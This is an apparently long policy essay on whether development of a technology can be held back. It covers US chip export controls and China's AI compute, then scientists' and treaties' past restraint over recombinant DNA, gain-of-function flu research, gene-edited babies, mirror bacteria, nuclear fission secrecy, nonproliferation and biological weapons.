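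In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), developers use compute to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a chip shortage slows both. If TSMC or ASML cut off every developer, the frontier would slow. Governments have so far restricted supplies only to some developers. This lengthens the leader's lead but does not directly delay the frontier. The leader may use the extra months for safety work or simply to stay further ahead.

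### What the export controls did

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips it could still sell there, and the US government later restricted some of those too.

The controls have left China short of compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) projected that the compute China owned in 2026 would be less than 5 percent of the American total. If the compute needed to build a model fell threefold a year, a developer with a twentieth of that amount would have to wait 33 months to build it. Yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only seven or eight months on most general measures.

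One reason for the difference is that a developer can match its foreign rivals even if its country has fewer chips overall. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American competitors. It judged that China had enough for a training run on about 100,000 chips, the scale of the largest American runs at the time. Chinese developers have also saved compute by copying, and have obtained more compute than the figures on chip ownership show.

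Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, so it is hard to say how much of the American lead the controls created. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months, compared with 12 months for the follower in his main example. If the model is roughly right, the shortage of chips has more effect on how long the United States could pause before being caught than on how far ahead it is today.

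### How the controls weakened

Chinese companies can legally rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. King estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute, though nobody knows the true amount. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips amid Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop Chinese developers from using data centres there, but it restricts new shipments rather than renting.

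Smugglers also supply an unknown number of chips. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that evasion of the controls and copying have kept Chinese laboratories close, and that stopping both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs about China.

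The controls also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Morgan Stanley expected Huawei to have 62 percent of China's domestic market for AI chips in 2026, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. New chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon can produce text 50 to 150 percent faster than the H20, one of the chips that Nvidia weakened for China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese firms had delivered 1.65 million data-centre chips, but puts these chips five to ten years behind the best American ones.

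Washington has also changed its own policy. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. IFP (2026), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. By that estimate, China's whole output would equal about 250,000 H200s, so counting Chinese chips one for one with H200s is misleading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce until 2028 or 2029.

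Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in one quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them even though it still had American approval (Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If the chips cost about as much as H100s did in 2025, that quarter's sales came to fewer than 80,000 chips. Trump said at one point that China had bought none because it wanted to develop its own. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argued that Chinese regulators no longer trusted American suppliers and would not let companies return to them, but the 2026 sales show that this claim was too strong.

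The Trump administration was still divided over chip sales when it tightened the rules in November, the same week the president was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A Chinese company can't rely on American chips if the rules keep changing, so it may look for another supplier even if the US decides to sell.

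### When an input stops being scarce

An input stops being scarce for a developer once it can get enough without the suppliers' consent. New suppliers can bring this about, and so can better methods that use less of the input. Suppose a developer needs *R* times as much compute as it can get outside the suppliers' control. If the amount it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year and the amount it can get grows by a factor of *s*, the shortage ends after

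ln(*R*)/ln(*gs*) years.

A developer with a twentieth of what it needs would face a shortage for 33 months if the requirement fell to a third each year, and for 20 months if the outside supply also doubled each year.

That is the time needed to match an existing level. The requirement at the frontier is rising, and if it triples every year while the outside supply doubles, the ratio of requirement to supply grows by 50 percent a year. CSIS expects that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make it harder for China to gather enough in one place.

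Suppliers that refuse to sell also shorten the scarcity, because the buyers they turn away spend their money with competitors. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as very far behind in making chips but with a long history of catching up in industries it cares about. A government that wants to use chips to secure a slowdown therefore has a reason to seek an agreement while China still needs foreign chips.

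## Restraint among scientists: genetic engineering and synthetic biology

Governments can control advanced chips because few companies make them. Many biology experiments are harder to control because any well-equipped laboratory can buy the materials and follow a published method. Biologists have still tried several times to keep one another from running experiments they thought dangerous, and some of those attempts worked for a while.

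### How to read historical cases

The research group AI Impacts has two collections of cases that try to establish when people give up a technology they could have had. *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a situation where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harm that would fall mainly on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case that the group has not studied.

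Matthijs Maas, who researches the governance of AI, has a broader list, which includes technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason. It has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), mentions mechanised sawmills, which the English neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. It also mentions a nuclear weapon that Edward Teller planned but never built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

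Maas argues that we underestimate how common restraint is because people remember the weapons states built far better than the ones they didn't. His later essay *No True Scotland* gives a more general example of gaps in the historical record. In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, much taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, and nobody now knows exactly what they looked like.

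He is probably right about the missing cases, but his own list is selective in the other direction. Like the lists of multiple discoveries, it contains the cases he was looking for, so its length doesn't show how often restraint fails.

A more serious weakness is that some of these technologies may not have been worth having. Maas suggests that electric cars lost their share of the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that batteries may have been too poor until recently, in which case giving up electric cars took no restraint.

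AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a similar doubt about its own cases. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, but no single company or country would collect all of that, so it is hard to say how tempted anyone was to pursue it. The most informative cases are those in which several people could have gone ahead and would have gained by doing so.

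What held the other scientists back also matters. For about thirty years after the first proposals for geoengineering, a taboo kept most climate scientists from studying it. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. Opinion can restrain a whole field with little effort, but it can change quickly when a respected person changes sides. A funder can restrain even scientists who disagree with it, as long as they need its money.

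| Restraint | How long it held | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from 1974 | 7 months | Opinion |
| Safety rules for recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Relaxed from late 1978 | The main American funder |
| Making bird flu more contagious, from 2012 | 1 year | Opinion |
| Making certain viruses more dangerous, from 2014 | 3 years | American government funding |
| Gene-edited babies, from 2015 | 3 years until the first known breach | Opinion, and laws in some countries |
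| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | No known breach by July 2026 | Opinion |

### Recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she attended, feared that the bacteria might give people cancer and urged Berg to stop. Berg at first saw no real danger, but after consulting colleagues he dropped the experiment. Pollack also helped draft a public warning, which he and his co-author never sent, as he recalls in Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

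Berg's decision delayed the field by about two years at most. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. That year another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Boyer and Stanley Cohen to put frog DNA into bacteria, where it multiplied. Morrow had chosen a frog gene because it was less likely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had worked, and he was upset because his group had lost its chance to be first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

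In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into bacteria. The committee also advised caution with animal DNA in general. Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, yet *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everybody observed it, including scientists who thought it unnecessary.

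The committee limited the moratorium to a short list of experiments, partly so that others would accept it, and promised a conference to decide what should happen next. The field was small, and the letter's signers were among its most eminent members. A scientist who broke the moratorium would also have had trouble benefiting, because getting credit for an experiment meant publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

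At the conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar on the Californian coast, the scientists agreed to end the moratorium and to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes matching precautions to risk as one of the two principles they adopted. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria meant to die outside them. Some experiments remained off limits.

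The organisers doubted until the end that they would reach any agreement. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if somebody was harmed, and his talk frightened many scientists into wanting rules. They also hoped that restraining themselves would keep politicians from doing it. Some later complained that the atmosphere had made it hard to speak or vote freely.

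In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, published guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. An American biologist who disagreed with the rules could now lose funding by ignoring them. The earlier moratorium had relied on scientists' opinion alone, but it had to last only seven months. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the work of a European scientific advisory committee that operated from 1975 to 1980.

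### How the rules worked once there was money to be made

The first serious test came in the race to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, put rat insulin genes into a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, mistakenly thinking it was ready for use. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but went on studying the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. Outsiders heard rumours of it, so a reporter called Boyer and the university investigated. An observer who spent that period in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

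The laboratory then published the result, reporting that it had used a plasmid the NIH had certified only three weeks before the work was finished. Some people suspected that the experiment had not happened as described. If it had, the guidelines had delayed the laboratory by only weeks.

Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, and many people had expected them to be the problem. Grace reports that they apparently always complied, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons not to be caught ignoring it. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the strictest rules, which covered natural genes from animals and people because these might carry hidden viruses. Its chemists built the insulin gene from scratch, which the rules did not restrict in the same way, and in 1978 the company produced human insulin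 in bacteria.

Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won the race to make insulin. On that account, the rules did more to change who made it first, and by what method, than to delay it, since the product arrived two years after the guidelines. The NIH began relaxing the rules in late 1978, when new findings suggested that bacteria could not easily use natural genes from higher organisms, and by 2015 few restrictions were left.

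The fears behind the moratorium turned out to be largely unfounded, so the scientists never had to decide whether to give up the technology for good. Grace doubts that they would have given it up easily. Some believed on principle that science should never be constrained, and several admitted that people tended to see danger in other people's experiments but not in their own.

Good precautions might not have been enough either. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better laboratories halve that rate. This would prevent half the harm if each escape gave people a stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.

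The case is therefore good evidence that a small field can stop briefly and then accept rules. It is weaker evidence about lasting halts, or about fields where people already expect large profits. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI development in which private actors restrained themselves with little help from government. It concluded that such efforts are more likely when the field is small, the risk is easy to see, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them, and the government looks ready to step in. Berg's effort met nearly all of these conditions. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that a similar consensus would be harder to reach now, because fields are larger and competition is fiercer.

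### Bird flu experiments

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations might let it do so. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would copy the work to make a weapon.

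An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals held the papers back for some months. The board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full by June 2012. The journals could have withheld the methods for longer, but other flu researchers already knew that the result was possible and roughly how the two groups had done it.

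In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more contagious. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, saying that governments had had time to review the risks. Few laboratories had the skills and secure facilities for this work, and the signatories led many of them. Nobody inspected those laboratories, but as with recombinant DNA, a scientist would have found it hard to publish an experiment that broke the pause. The signatories gave up a year of follow-up studies but no commercial product. Their main rivals had stopped too, so few of them had to fear falling behind. The pause came after the most disputed result, so it could delay only the work that followed from it.

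The American government imposed the next pause, which did not depend on the researchers' agreement. In 2014 staff at government laboratories mishandled anthrax and accidentally contaminated a sample with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding *gain-of-function* experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, if they were likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or contagious. About twenty projects had to stop at first, though the NIH later let some continue.

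The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of proposals. Fouchier and Kawaoka got permission to resume their work in early 2019. The funder's decision had stopped their work for more than four years, compared with one year for their earlier voluntary pause.

A funder can enforce such a pause because it reads the grant applications and progress reports. The US government could even hold back Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands with American money. But it could only ask laboratories with other funding to join the pause, and foreign governments remained free to pay for the same experiments.

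American policy became stricter in 2025. The day before a broader review system was due to start in May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order also ended funding for such research in China and other countries that the government considered a concern. In July the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Trump also asked for a plan to control research that receives no federal money, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

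### Gene-edited babies

*Heritable gene editing* changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. It became practical with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA that biologists developed in 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to try it in a pregnancy until the risks were better understood and there was broad agreement that it was appropriate. Many countries already prohibited it, but others had unclear laws or none.

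In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* so that they would resist HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and some had tried to talk him out of it, but none had spoken out publicly. Restraint based on peer opinion depends on someone being willing to report a colleague, and here nobody felt responsible for doing so.

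The restraint was also difficult to maintain because so many people could break it. Bird flu experiments need a high-security laboratory, while heritable editing needs only a fertility clinic and someone who can use CRISPR. The field is therefore exposed to the unilateralist's curse, since one person willing to go ahead can break the restraint even if everyone else holds back.

In March 2019, scientists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said that year that he wanted to produce edited babies, as He Jiankui had, but Russia's health ministry called the plan premature and he did not go ahead. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo. No other births of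 gene-edited babies were publicly confirmed in the next few years.

So the breach did not start a rush. Punishment may partly explain this, but clinics also had little to gain from editing embryos. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and fathers with HIV can already avoid infecting their children by much simpler means. Most clinics were giving up a risky procedure that hardly any patient needed, so this is a weaker example of restraint than it first appears.

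The temptation to edit embryos may be growing. In 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company that studies whether embryo editing can be made safe, and a second start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Both say they aim to prevent disease. If editing could also lower the risk of common illnesses or raise intelligence, far more parents would want it than the few who cannot use embryo testing to avoid passing on a genetic disease.

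Neither company needs an NIH grant, so the kind of control that stopped the flu experiments would not affect them. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That prevents a legal trial in the United States, but a company could look for a more permissive country. In May 2025 international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, but their call has no more force than the summit's 2015 statement.

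### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of each, so all known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. A *mirror bacterium* would be a cell built entirely from the opposite forms. Antibodies might not work against it, and the viruses and other microbes that normally limit bacteria might not recognise it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

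Scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992, but the warning had little effect for a long time. The European Union, the United States and China all funded work towards mirror life, some of it as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). In December 2024, 38 scientists published a much more detailed warning in *Science*, asking researchers not to make mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

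By July 2026 no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025, and in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. Both bodies can only advise governments. Public funders could do more to prevent the work, because a project on this scale would be hard to pay for without them. If the few that once supported it refused to fund it, most university laboratories could not do it.

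Restraint has required little sacrifice so far. Nobody can yet build a mirror cell, and experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years even if people were trying. There is no obvious product to give up, and the organism would endanger whoever made it. A state or company that believes the warning has little reason to race for it, so there is hardly a prisoner's dilemma. The danger comes from someone who doubts the warning or wants to cause harm.

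The research that makes the last step easier will be harder to stop. Chemists make mirror-image proteins because these last longer in the body and could become drugs. Other biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from its parts. Both groups have good reasons to continue, but someone else might be able to combine their results. The UN board noted that laboratories had already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" to build a mirror organism.

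Scientists therefore have to choose where to stop, and one possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome. Cells make their proteins in ribosomes, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can now. It would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror cell. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be easier to check than a ban on mirror cells, since only a few laboratories have the skills to attempt one, and a funder would see the project in a grant application years before anything could escape. But those laboratories would be giving up something they want, which the ban on mirror bacteria has not yet required of anyone.

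## Restraint by treaty: nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

A treaty can bind people who would ignore an appeal from their colleagues, and it can give countries the right to inspect one another. Governments have used treaties to restrain nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with very different results. But physicists were the first to try to hold back nuclear weapons, when few governments were interested.

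### The attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military. In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Whether anyone could build a bomb depended on how many neutrons each split released.

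Only two groups were trying to find out, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked alongside Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to stop both from publishing. Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" In March, just after German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he agreed to delay Columbia's papers.

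Under Szilard's plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to get credit for being first, but the editors would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, but the physicists in Paris had yet to agree.

Joliot-Curie's group refused in April. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had imagined, one that would have needed tons of natural uranium. They also expected others to publish, and coming second could have cost them the money they needed for research on nuclear power. The request had come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and Fermi had not mentioned secrecy when he wrote to Joliot-Curie in February. An American news service had also wrongly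 reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery, so the French thought it was no longer secret.

Their next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each split released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and the Americans gave up on secrecy and published too.

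So restraint failed with only two developers. The French called the Americans' proposal "very reasonable" but said it had come too late, which suggests something like a stag hunt in which one side did not believe the others would stop. Szilard still wanted Columbia to withhold its results. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join, because Columbia could read his results and he could not read Columbia's. Szilard's colleagues did not agree, so his argument was never tested.

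### Secrecy in 1940

American physicists were better at withholding results the following year. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use ordinary graphite to slow neutrons down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi objected angrily, but the senior physicist at Columbia overruled him. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that split easily, later named plutonium and used in the Nagasaki bomb.

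In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that was the first step towards plutonium, without noticing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he had set up, and within weeks the committee controlled which of them American journals printed. He needed only a few editors to cooperate, and he promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. The collapse of France also persuaded people who would have refused six months earlier.

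The secrecy about carbon may have mattered a great deal. German physicists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy made less difference if the historian Mark Walker is right that German officials knew purer graphite might work but thought heavy water would be cheaper.

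The censorship was also visible to other physicists. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer published anything on fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a bomb project. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) finds that the letter was not decisive, and Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it, although Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) repeats the popular story that he promptly started a project. Soviet spies had been reporting on British plans since September 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also credits such reports with raising the Kremlin's interest.

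The silence kept the methods from the Germans, but it also showed the Soviet Union that there were methods worth stealing. Shamberg describes a Soviet intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, who noticed the silence independently and asked agents in four countries to find out where the uranium research was going on.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only once international control of dangerous nuclear work was assured (Williams, 2005). Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the United Nations' new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would exercise this control everywhere, starting with the uranium mines. It would punish violators automatically, and no country could veto the punishment.

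The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have begun by surveying Soviet resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its uranium and the state of its research to bargain with, and that the plan asked it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. The Soviets proposed banning and destroying the weapons first, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project.

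Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have satisfied both the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspections thorough enough to find a hidden bomb project would also have shown American generals where to attack. Soviet fear of such an attack was reasonable, since several prominent Americans publicly favoured a preventive war.

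Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan on 31 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, because he knew Truman would not give up his.

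Many American officials were in no hurry to make a deal because they overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium and too little industry to catch up soon. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated this estimate in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union had been four years behind the United States, rather than the eight the estimate implied.

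Historians disagree about how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, said that intelligence had saved time, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. His team's first bomb copied the American plutonium design. But Shamberg stresses that Soviet nuclear physics was already excellent before the war. The Soviets also had some help from a public source, the official account of how the bomb was built, which the Americans published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of it in Russian.

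Historians have also asked whether a better plan could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe call the original plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have saved it. They cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Agreement was hard even with only two main parties, because each expected to lose a great deal by giving up the bomb and neither could check on the other at an acceptable risk.

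### Why so few countries have the bomb

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963. That month, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Swedish bomb by about 1961 (US intelligence, 1957) | Sweden never built one |
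| 10 nuclear powers by 1970 (Kennedy, 1963) | 6, including Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons |
| 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963) | 7, including India, which tested a device in 1974 |

In January 2026, nine countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had a total of 12,187 warheads. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Kennedy's forecast implied about one new nuclear power a year, but since then there has been about one a decade, counting South Africa.

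Yusuf found that early forecasters went wrong partly because they asked which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. The forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted. Miller (2015) argues that China's first test, in 1964, made American officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to the next. They had opposed the spread of the bomb only in some cases, but after the test they opposed it even among allies.

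The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty was meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb, and did not hold back the countries that already had it. The world's stock of warheads kept growing, reaching about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

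#### Controls on materials

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which a bomb-maker has to separate from the rest. Making plutonium requires a reactor, and a chemical plant to extract it from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a country could make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its inspectors therefore keep accounts of these materials, seal containers and install cameras.

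India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed a group to coordinate their nuclear exports. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had meanwhile taken designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Until 1991, Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who visited only the sites it had declared. The agency has since obtained wider inspection powers in the countries that agree to them.

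These controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and they give other governments time to notice. But the controls cannot be the main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, and Japan, Germany and Sweden could have built them but did not.

#### Alliances, inspections and demand

The political scientist Etel Solingen doubts that countries forgo nuclear weapons because American protection makes them unnecessary, according to *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010), a review of the research. Japan's interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with the reliability of the American security guarantee. Superpower support did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea from pursuing the bomb, and Egypt, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a guarantee. But an ally can also threaten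 to withdraw its protection. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, and both abandoned weapons programmes, though Taiwan later tried again and had to stop a second time.

It is hard to tell how much the treaty has achieved, because the countries that joined early tended to have the least use for a bomb. Solingen studied nine states and found that most decisions to forgo nuclear weapons, such as Japan's, came before ratification and did not result from it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after joining. Jacques Hymans points out that if the treaty were the main restraint, many more countries would have built bombs before it existed. Statistical studies have found some effect. In one, members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and the nuclear technology the treaty helped to spread cancelled out this effect. In another,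 members were as likely as other countries to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it.

Hymans thinks the treaty looks successful because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". Solingen finds that governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose by seeking a bomb. In the early 1990s, for example, Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse more than invasion, and they knew their access to foreign money depended on giving up their nuclear weapons.

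Low demand probably best explains why many countries never seriously tried to build nuclear weapons. Pressure from allies and difficulty getting materials explain more about those that tried and stopped. But demand also depends on what neighbours do. A country that is content without a bomb may want one as soon as a rival seems to be building one. Inspections can keep demand low by showing that the rival is not building one, even if they never catch a violation.

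Demand for nuclear weapons may now be rising. A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) told DW in 2026 that nuclear policy had changed drastically in Finland and Sweden since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Both used to campaign for disarmament. They now rely on their allies' weapons rather than building their own, so the number of nuclear states has not changed.

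### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to make, so the United States had more to gain from a world without them than from its own stockpile.

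The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments accepted this partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

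The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories disguised as civilian ones. Over the next two decades tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The deception was fairly easy because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

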